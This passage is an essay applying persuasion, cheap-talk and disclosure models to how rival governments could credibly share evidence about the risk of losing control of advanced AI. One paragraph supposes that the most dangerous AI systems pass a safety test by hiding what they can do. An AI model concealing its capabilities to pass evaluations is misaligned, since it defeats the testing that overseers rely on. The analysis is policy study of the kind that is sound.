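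Before any testing, a protocol would have to specify which systems the sender will test, on what tasks, how many times, and what will count as an alarm. It would also have to convince the rival of the test's error rates. If the sender's best test has a false alarm rate of 25.9 percent but the rival thinks it is 40 percent, an alarm raises the rival's estimate to only 0.22. Error rates are harder to demonstrate for AI than for medicine. A drug trial compares patients who got the drug with patients who didn't, but nobody can compare worlds in which advanced AI escaped control with worlds in which it didn't. The closest substitute is probably to try the test on systems that engineers have built to resist correction, and on others that they know will accept it. It is uncertain whether the error rates would be the same for much more capable systems.

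Even one secret rerun can make a test unconvincing. Suppose the sender runs its best test twice and reports an alarm if either run produced one. If the runs err independently, the false alarm rate rises to 45 percent. A rival that suspects the rerun estimates the danger at 0.20 after an alarm and keeps racing.

The sender can fix this by using a stricter test. If the rival knows that the sender can run the test twice, a false alarm rate of 14 percent per run restores the original result. For ten runs, the rate has to be about 3 percent. Arieli and Stewart prove more generally that the sender can do as well as with full commitment even if the rival knows only how likely each number of runs is, provided that the sender can always run at least one test and can't forge the results. So a state might not need public testing or full reporting, but it does need results that the rival can check for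 forgery.

Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, are less optimistic about rivals that have more than two possible responses. In their model, the sender commits to one public test but may run others in secret and publish only the results that suit it. When the rival has only two responses, the option to run secret tests need not hurt the sender. In the running example, a rival that has heard the alarm is already slowing down, and a rival that hasn't is sure the danger is manageable, so the sender gains nothing from a secret test.

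Suppose, though, that the rival slows down when its risk estimate reaches 0.30 and halts at 0.67, and that the sender prefers a halt to a slowdown. After an alarm, the sender may want to run a second, decisive test and publish it only if it proves the danger is real. The rival expects this. If it thinks there was an even chance that the sender could run such a test, and hears nothing more, its estimate falls from 0.30 to 0.18 and it goes back to racing, so the possibility of a second test undoes the effect of the alarm.

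Arieli and Stewart's main result avoids this problem because it puts no limit on how the rival reacts to evidence it didn't expect. The rival could keep racing even after unexpected proof that the danger was real, which removes the sender's temptation. It is hard to believe a government would react that way, and once Arieli and Stewart rule it out, they need essentially the same condition as Dai and colleagues.

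Dai and colleagues also find that if the rival knows exactly how many extra tests the sender can run, the sender can prove it has hidden nothing by running that many and publishing them all. For AI, the sender would have to let the rival measure its testing capacity, which a security service would dislike. Disclosure rules alone may not be enough, judging by the paper's example from medicine. American law requires the sponsors of many drug trials to report their results within a year, but only about 41 percent of the 4,209 such trials due in 2018 and 2019 were reported on time.

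Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, in theory, persuasion can still work if the sender keeps the right to withhold a result, as long as the receiver knows what test was run and the sender's reports are true. A rival that hears nothing assumes the sender disliked the result, so hiding it achieves nothing. But this requires the rival to know which results the sender dislikes. A government might withhold a reassuring result because it wanted its rival afraid, or an alarming one because it showed how capable its systems were. If both are plausible, the rival can't tell what silence means, and the sender is better off without the right to withhold results.

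Kamenica and Gentzkow list several settings in which commitment is realistic. American prosecutors have a constitutional duty to disclose evidence that favours the accused, and companies sign contracts about what they will measure. Neither has an equivalent between Washington and Beijing. In the simplest case on the list, a soft drink maker runs a taste test in public, and the customer sees both the test and the result. That case might have an equivalent, because it needs no higher authority. A rival whose own experts watched in person as the sender tested its systems would be in the customer's position.

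A sender that is the rival's only source of evidence never loses by being able to commit, since it can commit to whatever it would have done otherwise. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) shows that this can fail when several senders compete. In its model, the receiver sees each sender's design and then consults only one sender. If every sender has some chance, however small, of sharing the receiver's interests, the receiver learns everything it needs in every equilibrium. In one example, two lobbyists do worse with the ability to commit than without it.

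The same pressure would act on a state whose rival could turn to another test, run by an independent laboratory or a third country. The sender's best test is worth 2.00 to the rival. A competitor could offer one with 20 percent false alarms, worth 2.16, and somebody else could then offer one with fewer. If this went on until there were no false alarms, the rival would slow down exactly when the danger was real, which is 10 percent of the time.

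## Persuasion when the two sides start from different estimates

A test can't raise a rival's estimate on average if both sides start from the same prior, but two governments seldom do. Suppose the receiver still puts the chance that the danger is real at 0.10, while the sender puts it at 0.50. They have seen the same facts, each knows the other's figure, and neither has secret evidence. They simply disagree, so the receiver learns nothing new from the sender's higher estimate.

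In *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, Alonso and Câmara (2016) analyze how different starting estimates affect persuasion. They note that such differences can arise where there is no experimental evidence or historical record to bring people to a common view. Loss of control of advanced AI fits that description because there is no series of past cases to count.

The model keeps the committed sender and adds two assumptions. First, both sides give every possibility some chance, because no evidence could move a rival that was certain the danger was manageable. Second, even if they disagree about how likely the danger is, they agree on the test's error rates, such as how often it would sound an alarm if the danger were real. Two governments would find the second assumption much harder to satisfy.

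### One alarm, two readings

Suppose an honest test detects real danger 80 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 20 percent of the time. An alarm raises the receiver's estimate of the danger from 0.10 to 0.31, just over its action threshold of 0.30, and a clear result lowers the estimate to 0.03. The sender starts at 0.50 and moves to 0.80 after an alarm or 0.20 after a clear result.

Any test result multiplies both sides' odds (the probability of danger divided by the probability of no danger) by the same factor, which is four for an alarm. The sender's odds therefore stay nine times as high as the receiver's, as they were at the start. Alonso and Câmara prove more generally that anyone who knows both priors and one side's posterior can work out the other side's posterior without knowing what the test was. Disagreement therefore gives the sender no new ways to move its rival, and only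 changes how likely the sender thinks each result is.

The receiver expects an alarm 26 percent of the time, so its expected posterior is 0.26 × 0.31 + 0.74 × 0.03, or 0.10, the same as its prior. The sender expects an alarm half the time, so it expects the receiver's estimate to average 0.5 × 0.31 + 0.5 × 0.03, or 0.17. Both calculations are correct given each side's starting estimate. The receiver's estimate would average 0.17 if the danger were real in half of all such situations and 0.10 if it were real in a tenth of them, so the sender's expectation of success is only as accurate as its own estimate of the danger.

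### When disagreement helps the sender

Kamenica and Gentzkow's graph still gives the best test if the horizontal axis is the sender's estimate. The receiver reaches 0.30 when the sender reaches 0.79, so for a sender that only wants a slowdown, the step in the graph moves to 0.79. Under Alonso and Câmara's condition, the sender gains nothing if and only if a straight line can touch the graph at the sender's prior and never fall below the graph. No such line exists here, so the sender can gain from a test. A line that passes through 0 at 0.50 and reaches 1 by 0.79 must be below 0 to the left of 0.50, where the graph is at 0.

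The best test is the same as with a shared prior, with a false alarm rate of 25.9 percent. But the sender now expects it to produce a slowdown 63 percent of the time, while the receiver still expects a slowdown a third of the time.

A worried sender also loses less by being cautious about its rival's prior. The economist Kosterina studies a sender that doesn't know the receiver's prior and plans for the worst one it considers possible. If the receiver's prior could be anything from 0.06 to 0.14, planning for 0.06 means cutting the false alarm rate to about 15 percent. A sender whose own prior is 0.50 then expects a slowdown 57 percent of the time instead of 63 percent. For a sender whose prior is 0.10, the chance falls from 33 percent to 23 percent, because most of the slowdowns it expects come from false alarms.

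If the receiver responds gradually, cutting its pace in proportion to its estimate, the sender cares only about the receiver's average estimate after a test, and it gains from a test exactly when it is more worried than the receiver. If the receiver instead cuts its pace by the square root of its estimate, a sender with the same prior does best to keep quiet, and being more worried is not always enough to make a test worthwhile. When the receiver's estimate is 0.10, no test helps unless the sender's estimate exceeds about 0.21. A sender at 0.15 would therefore not want a test, but a sender at 0.50 would, since a test that is always right raises the cut it expects from 32 percent to 50 percent.

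In some conflicts, the sender cannot gain from persuasion whatever the two sides' priors. In one of Alonso and Câmara's examples, the receiver matches its policy to its estimate of the facts, while the sender wants the policy to move in the opposite direction from the facts. Any honest result then moves the receiver away from what the sender wants.

That example has only two possible states of the world. With three or more, Alonso and Câmara find that a sender gains from some test for almost every pair of priors, as long as the receiver's action depends only on the average value it expects and the sender's payoff varies smoothly with that action. The sender can gain even when it is less convinced than the receiver. They illustrate this with a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project that could have a benefit of 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician gives these values probabilities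 of 85, 10 and 5 percent, and the bureaucrat gives them 10, 40 and 50 percent. The bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects, which is 1.7, while the politician expects only 1.1.

The politician expects that revealing the truth would lower the bureaucrat's effort, so the politician runs a test that reveals only whether the benefit is exactly 1.5. If the benefit isn't 1.5, the bureaucrat concludes that it is probably 2 and raises his effort to 1.83. The politician thinks this result is 90 percent likely, because it also occurs if the benefit is 1, and so expects an average effort of 1.80.

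A safety test would have the same structure if harmless AI systems passed, moderately dangerous ones failed, and the most dangerous passed by hiding what they can do. A sender that thought its systems were harmless would expect them to pass, and a pass would further alarm a rival that already suspected they were the most dangerous kind.

Disagreement may also explain why industry-funded studies often seem to favor the industry, a pattern Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbyist example didn't predict. Alonso and Câmara point out that if the lobbyist and the politician disagree from the start, the lobbyist almost always gains from commissioning a study, and the best study for the lobbyist often reveals only part of the truth.

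The receiver doesn't necessarily lose by starting from a different estimate, even a mistaken one. In *Changing Simplistic Worldviews*, Senkov and Kerman (2024) consider a company that cares only about whether a project is profitable and a consultant who cares only about whether it is sustainable. The company knows how likely each quality is, but wrongly treats them as unrelated. In their example, this makes it underestimate how often its interests match the consultant's. The consultant therefore has to offer more informative advice to be believed, and the company's payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.64. They find that the mistake helps the receiver only when it has this effect. A government that saw too little common interest with its rival might also end up with better evidence, as long as the rival still wanted to persuade it.

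### Each side expects to be proved right

The sender, whose estimate is 0.50, expects the receiver's estimate to rise towards its own. The receiver thinks an alarm is only 26 percent likely, so it expects the sender's estimate to fall towards its own, to an average of 0.36.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) prove in *Information Validates the Prior* that this holds generally under certain conditions, and that better evidence strengthens the effect. If the test were right 90 percent of the time in both directions, the sender would expect the receiver's estimate to average 0.26 instead of 0.17. If it were always right, the sender would expect the receiver's estimate to average 0.50, and the receiver would expect the sender's to average 0.10. Two governments that disagree can therefore both favour an accurate test, because each expects the result to move the other toward its own view. That may be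 the best argument for joint testing between rivals, since neither has to doubt its own view to agree to it.

The theorem has two conditions, which matter once there are more than two possible levels of danger:

- The priors must be ordered. As the level of danger rises, the probability that the more worried side gives it, divided by the probability that the other side gives it, must never fall.
- The test must be monotone. Its results can be ranked from reassuring to alarming, and the more alarming of any two results becomes relatively more likely as the danger increases.

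With only two states, as in the running example, both conditions always hold. Without ordered priors, a side may expect the other's estimate to move past its own instead of stopping short of it. Without a monotone test, it may expect the other's estimate to move away from its own. In the politician's example, the priors are ordered, but the test groups the lowest benefit with the highest, so the less convinced politician expects the bureaucrat's estimate to go up, away from the politician's own.

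Kartik and colleagues also show that, under the same conditions, both sides expect a more informative test to leave them closer together on average. A single result can still push them apart. After an alarm, the gap between sender and receiver grows from 0.40 to 0.49, because the sender's estimate rises by 0.30 and the receiver's by only 0.21. Diplomats who saw this might conclude that the rival had ignored the evidence, even though it had responded correctly.

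### Does agreeing to a test prove sincerity?

The theorem implies that a sender more worried than its rival expects an honest test to raise the rival's estimate, while a less worried sender expects the test to lower it. A state that agrees to an honest test might therefore seem to have shown that it believes its own warning.

The inference works if the sender wants to raise the receiver's average estimate. Suppose the sender warns of danger but privately puts its probability at 0.02, while the receiver puts it at 0.10. The sender expects the 80 percent test to raise an alarm only 21 percent of the time and the receiver's estimate to fall to 0.087 on average. If the receiver cut its pace in proportion to its estimate, this sender would refuse the test.

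In the running example, though, the receiver never slows down without a test and always slows down when the test raises an alarm. A sender that doesn't believe its own warning therefore still gets a slowdown 21 percent of the time, and it agrees to the test as readily as a sincere sender does.

| Sender's own estimate | Slowdown expected from the 80% test | Rival's average estimate expected from the 80% test | Slowdown expected from a test that is always right |
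|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 21% | 0.087 | 2% |
| 0.10 | 26% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.17 | 50% |

An insincere sender does better with a test that is always right than with no test, since a 2 percent chance of persuading the rival is better than none. The politician's example weakens the inference further, because a less convinced sender there can raise even the receiver's average estimate by choosing a test that isn't monotone. Alonso and Câmara add that when there are three or more states, a sender whose payoff is the exact opposite of the receiver's still gains from some test at almost every pair of priors. The rival therefore can't infer belief or goodwill from an offer to test without also looking at what kind of test it is.

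Agreeing to a test is better evidence of the sender's sincerity if it also harms the sender, for example by revealing how capable its systems are. Suppose a slowdown is worth 1 to the sender. To run the 80 percent test, it would accept a loss of up to 0.50 if its estimate were 0.50, but only up to 0.21 if its estimate were 0.02, so a loss of 0.30 would deter the insincere sender. With a test that is always right, a loss of 0.05 would be enough. Kartik and colleagues find a similar pattern in a model where people who know something about their own ability can pay to take a test. Only those above some cutoff pay, and a more informative test raises the cutoff.

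Proof of sincerity also has to give the receiver a reason to change its estimate. If the two states have seen the same facts, learning that the sender sincerely puts the danger at 0.50 gives the receiver no such reason, because it already knew they disagreed.

The sender's belief matters when it may rest on evidence the receiver lacks, as in Kartik and colleagues' testing model. Suppose that one sender in six has evidence that justifies an estimate of 0.50 and the rest have evidence that justifies 0.02, so that the average matches the receiver's estimate of 0.10. If only the senders with the higher estimate accept a costly test, accepting it raises the receiver's estimate to 0.50 before any result arrives. An alarm then raises it to 0.80, and a clear result lowers it to 0.20.

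When senders can have many levels of worry instead of two, the least worried sender that still accepts expects the result to lower the receiver's estimate. The other senders that accept are more worried, so once it accepts, the receiver's estimate is higher than its own. It goes ahead because refusing would look worse.

### Evidence that arrives slowly

So far each test has delivered its result at once, but research on AI risk accumulates over months or years, and the rival has to choose a policy in the meantime. *Slow persuasion* (Escudé and Sinander, 2023) models a sender that can produce evidence only gradually. Everyone sees the evidence as it arrives, so the sender can't hide any of it, but it can stop producing evidence at any time. At every moment, the receiver does what looks best on its current estimate.

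They apply the model to a disagreement purely about beliefs, in which both sides would want the same action if they knew the truth. In the running example, the sender would share the receiver's payoffs from racing, which are 3 when the danger is manageable and −7 when it is real. If evidence came all at once, this sender would reveal everything, since a receiver that knows the truth does what the sender wants.

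When evidence comes slowly, the sender risks losing a slowdown it has already achieved. Suppose the receiver's estimate has just reached 0.30 and the receiver has slowed down, while the sender's estimate is 0.79. If the sender continues, a little reassuring evidence will send the receiver back to racing while the sender still puts the danger at, say, 0.75 and values racing at −4.5. If the sender stops, it keeps the slowdown but gives up the chance of discovering that the danger was manageable.

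Whether the sender stops or continues depends on how fast evidence arrives, how noisy it is and how patient the sender is. Solving Escudé and Sinander's equations with the running example's numbers gives rough thresholds. If a sender's estimate is 0.50 and it discounts the future at 20 percent a year, it keeps providing evidence until the truth is known only if each year's evidence is at least as informative as a test that is right 80 percent of the time. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a test that is right 66 percent of the time is enough. If the evidence is weaker, the sender stops as soon as the receiver slows down.

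A smaller disagreement makes openness easier. With the sender at 0.30 instead of 0.50, the requirement at the 20 percent discount rate drops from 80 to 68 percent. Escudé and Sinander prove that a sender of this kind is worse off the further the receiver's prior is from its own, and that, for any given disagreement, it stops short of the whole truth if evidence comes slowly enough. *Slow persuasion* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, shows that if the two sides share preferences and value information, a sender that is patient enough, or whose evidence is clear enough, reveals everything whatever the two priors are.

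In the model, the receiver can switch between racing and slowing down without a lasting penalty, and losses build up gradually. But a loss of control might be sudden and permanent. A sender that expected one soon would probably have more reason to stop while its rival was being careful, even if it was patient about everything else.

A purely competitive sender stops at 0.30 however fast the evidence arrives, because it already has the slowdown it wanted and further evidence could only reverse it. Continuing to test in the open after a rival has slowed down is therefore better evidence of good intentions than agreeing to the first test. Stopping is much weaker evidence about a state's intentions, since a well-meaning but impatient state would stop at the same point.

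## Why a rival discounts a warning from its competitor

So far the sender has either made its evidence public or committed in advance to report what a test found. Most warnings between governments do neither. An official who has read the classified file tells the other side that the danger is real, and the other side has to decide how much to believe. Economists call such messages cheap talk because the sender gives up nothing by sending them and the receiver can't check them.

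### Talk without commitment

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of cheap talk. A sender who knows something the receiver doesn't, such as how severe a danger is, sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects both. In equilibrium, the sender divides the possible levels of severity into ranges and in effect reports only which range the truth falls in. The sender can convey more when the two sides' preferences are closer.

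Suppose the severity is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and the rival wants to cut its pace by exactly that amount. The sender always wants a cut 0.10 larger. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual cut and the one it wants. If the rival believed exact figures, the sender would inflate them. The most it can credibly report is whether the severity is above or below 0.30. A rival that hears "below" cuts its pace by 0.15, and one that hears "above" cuts it by 0.65. At a severity of exactly 0.30, the sender wants a cut of 0.40, halfway between the two, so it has no reason to prefer either message. At any other severity, it prefers the true one.

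The alarming message is the vaguer of the two because it covers everything from 0.30 to 1. If the sender wants a cut only 0.05 larger than the rival prefers, it can use three ranges. If it wants a cut at least 0.25 larger, the rival can't believe anything it says.

In the running example, the rival can only race or slow down, and a sender that wants the lead always warns. If the rival is sure it faces such a sender, a warning leaves its estimate at 0.10 and it keeps racing, even when the warning is true. With commitment, the same sender could get the rival to slow down one time in three.

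A warning carries information only if the sender would prefer that the rival keep racing when the danger is manageable. Suppose that in the manageable case a slowdown would give the sender a lead worth 2 but lose it some trade and shared discoveries. If that loss is 2.5, the sender warns only when the danger is real, so a warning can raise the rival's estimate to 1.00. If the loss is 1.5, the sender always warns and the estimate stays at 0.10. How much the sender fears a real loss of control makes no difference, because the rival is judging whether the sender would give the same warning if the danger were manageable.

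Whether a sender loses from false alarms also determines which test it would commit to. A sender that loses from them would choose a test that is always right, but it can get the same result by talking. Commitment therefore helps only a sender that nobody has reason to believe. Even a sender that loses from false alarms needs a rival that listens. If the rival treats every statement as noise, the sender has no reason to choose its words carefully, so ignoring them remains a stable outcome.

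### A sender whose motive the rival knows

Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, study senders that care only about what the receiver does, whatever the facts, and whose preferences the receiver knows. Salespeople on commission are one of their examples. A state that simply wants its rival to fall behind is also this kind of sender.

Lipnowski and Ravid's main result adapts the graph from the basic theory, in which a sender with commitment can reach any point on a string stretched over the top of its payoff curve. Without commitment, the string can join only points of equal height, because the sender would never use a message that brought a lower payoff than another. In the running example, only estimates of 0.30 or more bring the sender anything, so if one message did, every message would have to produce an estimate of at least 0.30. That is impossible because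 the estimates must average to the prior of 0.10, so the sender gets 0. They reach the same conclusion about any adviser with a single proposal, where neither side can do better than with no information.

A sender with several proposals can do better. Suppose the danger, if it is real, would come from one of three lines of research, each equally likely, and the sender knows which. The rival can drop one line, which lowers its payoff by 0.6. Dropping one at random gives it an average payoff of 1.77, compared with 2.00 from racing on all three, so it drops none. If it knew which line to drop, it would avoid the catastrophe and be sure of 2.40. A sender that gains equally from the loss of any line has no reason to name the wrong one. So the rival can believe the sender about where the danger lies while ignoring its claims about how likely the danger is.

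*Clearly Biased Experts* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2008) shows that such comparisons can be credible and quite detailed even when everyone knows the expert's motive. Credible comparison is harder when the expert prefers one option. In an example from Lipnowski and Ravid, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, one good and one bad. The think tank values the second reform at 2, the first at 1 and the status quo at 0. The lawmaker initially thinks either reform could be the good one, and adopts a reform only if it has at least a three-quarters chance of being good.

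In the think tank's best equilibrium, it recommends the second reform whenever that reform is good, and also a third of the time when it isn't. The lawmaker then puts the chance that the second reform is good at exactly three quarters, and adopts it only half the time. A recommendation for the first reform is always right, and the lawmaker always follows it. The think tank therefore expects a payoff of 1 from either message, compared with 0 without communication and 1.67 with commitment. If a state warned its rival against research in which the rival was ahead, it would be like the think tank recommending its favourite reform, and the rival would follow the advice only some of the time.

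Onuchic (2022) finds in *Advisors with Hidden Motives* that a receiver may not gain from knowing an adviser's motive. In her model, a seller discloses information to steer buyers towards more profitable products. If a rule forces the seller to reveal how profitable each sale is, steering stops working and the seller may disclose less.

### Why states misrepresent what they know

Political scientists studying war have examined why rivals' announcements can be worthless. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when both would be better off with a settlement that avoided the costs. A common answer is that leaders misjudge each other's strength or willingness to fight. Fearon argues that this is incomplete because leaders could ask each other. In his account, the answers don't help because leaders know things about their own capabilities and resolve that others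 don't, and have reasons to misrepresent them.

In one model, one state decides how much disputed territory to grab, and the other can announce beforehand what it would fight for. If a tough announcement led to a smaller grab, every state would make one, however little it wanted to fight. The announcement therefore changes neither the size of the grab nor the risk of war.

Fearon illustrates this with the July 1914 crisis. On 18 July the German secretary of state, Jagow, wrote to his ambassador in London that there was sure to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning was true but had little effect, because German leaders already had a reason to dismiss it as bluster.

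A warning about AI ought to be easier to check than the Russian one. Only Russia could know its own resolve, but a rival can study in its own laboratories whether advanced AI resists correction. This advantage is smaller if the sender is well ahead, since the signs of danger may appear only in systems that the rival hasn't built yet.

Fearon would also question the previous section's assumption that two governments can simply disagree. He follows the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. On that view, if a sender estimates the risk at 0.50 and its rival at 0.10, either the sender has evidence that the rival lacks or one of them is reasoning badly. If the sender has evidence, its estimate should carry some weight, but the sender then also has private information it could misrepresent. If the two sides started from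 different priors, the sender's estimate gives the rival no reason to change its own. A sceptical rival can dismiss the warning in either case.

States also hide information that would help their case. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Convincing the Russians of those odds might have won Japan concessions. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of the army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. A state faces a similar choice if it can prove its AI is dangerous only by showing how advanced that AI is.

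A state can sometimes let its opponent check a claim directly. Lindsey's *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* describes the siege of Munfordville, Kentucky, in 1862. The Union commander, John Wilder, had refused several demands for surrender that cited overwhelming Confederate numbers, and then asked to see the force for himself. A Confederate general rode with him along the lines while he counted the artillery. Now that he had evidence for the claim, Wilder surrendered.

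### Evidence that the sender can hold back

Game theorists use verifiable disclosure to model cases in which the sender can withhold evidence but can't forge it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes this and cheap talk as the two main ways of modelling direct communication. The best-known result about disclosure is that withholding evidence may achieve nothing.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom considers a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal any of them. The buyer knows the salesman wants a sale. Milgrom shows that in every sequential equilibrium, where the buyer must respond sensibly to any report, the salesman reveals everything that matters to the buyer. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

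Suppose a sender has one test result, graded from 1 (reassuring) to 5 (very alarming), and wants its rival to be as worried as possible. A sender with a 5 shows it. A rival that sees no result can therefore rule out a 5, so a sender with a 4 does better to show it than to let the rival assume something lower. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and then a 2. Only a sender with a 1 gains nothing by showing its result, so the rival takes silence to mean a 1. In the running example, if the rival knows that the sender ran one 80/20 test (the test from the previous section, which is right 80 percent of the time), silence lowers the rival's estimate to 0.03, exactly as a published clear result would.

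Milgrom excludes another kind of equilibrium, in which the buyer decides to ignore every report and the salesman therefore doesn't bother to make useful ones, because he finds it unreasonable for a buyer to ignore precise information. But a government might still ignore it if it feared looking gullible at home.

The argument also assumes that the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom noted that a salesman might conceal more if the buyer didn't know how much data he had. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold forecasts they could release without helping competitors. In his model, investors can't be sure that a manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

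Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the sender has run the 80/20 test, and expects the sender to publish only alarms. When the sender publishes nothing, the rival's estimate falls from 0.10 to 0.07. This helps a sender that is hiding a clear result, because publishing it would have lowered the estimate to 0.03, but it hurts a sender that never ran the test, because the rival becomes slightly less worried without a test result to justify it.

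Silence is also hard to interpret, because a government might hide an alarming result that showed how capable its systems were. Lindsey shows that both strong and weak states may conceal their capabilities, even when they could prove them convincingly and for free, because an uninformed opponent is more likely to choose the wrong military strategy.

Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, find that managers disclose news only if it is good enough, both when disclosure is costly and when investors don't know whether the manager is informed. In their model, more public information can lead managers to disclose more, contrary to the usual intuition that it makes disclosure redundant. If the same held for governments, open research on AI risk might lead them to disclose some of what they know.

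### One alarm out of how many?

A single result can be genuine and still mislead if the sender picked it from a pile. When the rival knows that there was one 80/20 test, an alarm raises its estimate from 0.10 to 0.31, and it slows down. If it suspects that the sender ran five such tests and would have shown any alarm, the same result means much less. Assuming that the tests err independently, the chance that all five stay silent when the danger is manageable is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, or 33 percent. A sender with no real danger to report would therefore have an alarm to show 67 percent of the time. If the danger is real, it almost always has one. The rival's estimate after the alarm is

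0.10 × 0.9997 ÷ (0.10 × 0.9997 + 0.90 × 0.672) = 0.14,

and it keeps racing.

| Tests the rival suspects | Sender has an alarm to show, if danger real | Sender has an alarm to show, if manageable | Rival's estimate after one alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 96% | 36% | 0.23 |
| 3 | 99% | 49% | 0.18 |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 67% | 0.14 |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 89% | 0.11 |

In the basic theory, the secret rerun did similar damage to a committed test. Here the sender never promised anything, so the rival has to guess how many tests it ran. If the rival thinks there was either one test or five, it has to be about 98 percent sure there was only one before a single alarm makes it slow down. The figure is so high partly because an alarm from the 80/20 test barely clears the threshold for slowing down even when the rival is certain there was only one test. But a government with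 large AI laboratories can easily run far more than five tests, and nobody outside can count them.

A rival's estimate of the risk rises as it sees more alarms. Milgrom analyses a buyer who can take in only some of a salesman's data, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the most favourable items. If the sender does the same with the five tests, a rival with time for only two results sees two alarms whenever the sender has them. Those two alarms raise its estimate to 0.296, just short of the threshold. If it has time for three results and all three are alarms, its estimate is 0.64.

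Misplaced trust lowers the rival's payoff more than misplaced suspicion does, as in the first section's tampering example, but here the difference is far larger. Taking a single alarm at face value when the sender ran five tests lowers the rival's average payoff from 2.00 to 0.88. Ignoring an alarm from a sender that ran only one test reduces it by just 0.02.

Selective disclosure doesn't always harm the receiver. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019), in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, find that both sides can benefit when firms or political campaigners choose what to disclose after learning about a particular consumer or voter. A sender with hundreds of test results might pick the few that bear on the kind of system its rival is building, which would save the rival time. But the rival would have to believe that the sender chose those results because they were relevant, not because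 they were alarming.

### After an exaggeration comes out

Governments deal with each other repeatedly, and Fearon allows that a costless announcement can be credible if states expect to meet often enough in similar situations to build reputations. A rival that remembers past warnings can learn what kind of sender it faces.

Suppose a rival thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the sender is careful. A careful sender warns 95 percent of the time when a danger is real and 5 percent of the time when it is manageable. An exaggerating sender always warns when a danger is real and warns half the time when it is manageable. A warning then raises the rival's estimate that the danger is real from 0.10 to 0.43, and the rival slows down. If the rival later discovers that the danger was manageable, its confidence that the sender is careful drops from 80 to 29 percent. When the sender warns about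 a new danger with the same prior probability, the rival's estimate rises only to 0.23, and the rival races even if this warning is true. To be believed again, the sender would have to stay silent about two dangers that prove manageable. A careful sender that makes one honest mistake loses the same amount of credibility.

The risk of losing credibility deters exaggeration only if the sender cares enough about being believed later. Suppose a purely competitive sender gains 1 from each year its rival slows down, and one new possible danger arises each year. The rival believes every warning until it catches a false one, and none after that. An exaggeration gains the sender 1 now. Staying honest gains it an average of only 0.10 a year, because one danger in ten is real. The sender does better by being honest only if it discounts the future by no more than 10 percent a year, or 5 percent if the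 rival catches only half of the exaggerations. A 10 percent chance each year of the race being decided would be enough to give the sender reason to exaggerate.

Reputation is also an imperfect substitute for commitment. Lipnowski and Ravid cite a result by Best and Quigley about a lasting sender that faces a succession of short-lived receivers, as a country might face successive foreign leaders. Without a mediator, such a sender can credibly reveal only which group of cases the truth belongs to. It can't be trusted to sound a false alarm in exactly a quarter of the manageable cases, because it would prefer to sound one in all of them. With only two possible states, it can therefore only tell the truth or reveal nothing useful, so it gets a slowdown at most 10 percent of the time instead of one time in three.

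The two sides may disagree about what happened in their past dealings. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) models rivals that observe each other's actions imperfectly and don't know what the other has observed. A single misperception can then start a long period of conflict between states that would both prefer peace. The paper cites Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as speaker of the U.S. House, which most Americans considered consistent with the status quo and China considered a significant escalation. Similarly, a rival could mistake an accurate warning for an exaggeration, and the sender could go on issuing warnings without knowing that the rival now discounts them.

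A sender can build a reputation for honesty only if the truth eventually comes out. If a rival heeds a warning about losing control of AI and nothing goes wrong, the outcome looks the same whether the warning was true or false, so a sender who exaggerated isn't caught and an honest one gets no credit for helping to avert the danger. If the rival ignores a true warning, the proof may be an accident that leaves no later chance to trust the sender more. Reputation therefore works better for smaller claims that a rival can check within months, such as a prediction of what the next generation of systems will be able to do.

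## What can make a self-interested warning credible

A self-interested state can make its warnings more believable by giving up some control over its test results, making sacrifices that an insincere sender would avoid, or letting someone else supply the evidence. Its credibility depends largely on whether it gains more from a rival's slowdown when the danger is real than when the danger is manageable.

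### A testing agency that might bend

The basic Bayesian persuasion model assumes that the sender can't tamper with results, while cheap talk models assume that nothing constrains what the sender says. Most government testing agencies are probably somewhere in between. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models a sender that announces how an institution will produce a report. With some probability, the institution is independent and does as announced. Otherwise, the sender learns the truth and chooses the report itself. The receiver knows this probability but can't tell whether the sender chose the report it received.

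In the running example, suppose the announced test is always right and the rival thinks the report is honest with probability q. A sender that wants a slowdown and controls the report always raises an alarm. The rival's estimate after an alarm is therefore

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × (1 − q)),

which reaches 0.30 only if q is at least about 0.74. If the announced test makes errors of its own, the rival needs more confidence in the agency:

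| Announced test | Alarm if danger real | Alarm if manageable | Lowest q at which an alarm works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 0% | 0.74 |
| Test from the first section | 90% | 20% | 0.96 |
| 80/20 test | 80% | 20% | 0.99 |
| Sender's best test under full commitment | 100% | 25.9% | 1.00 |

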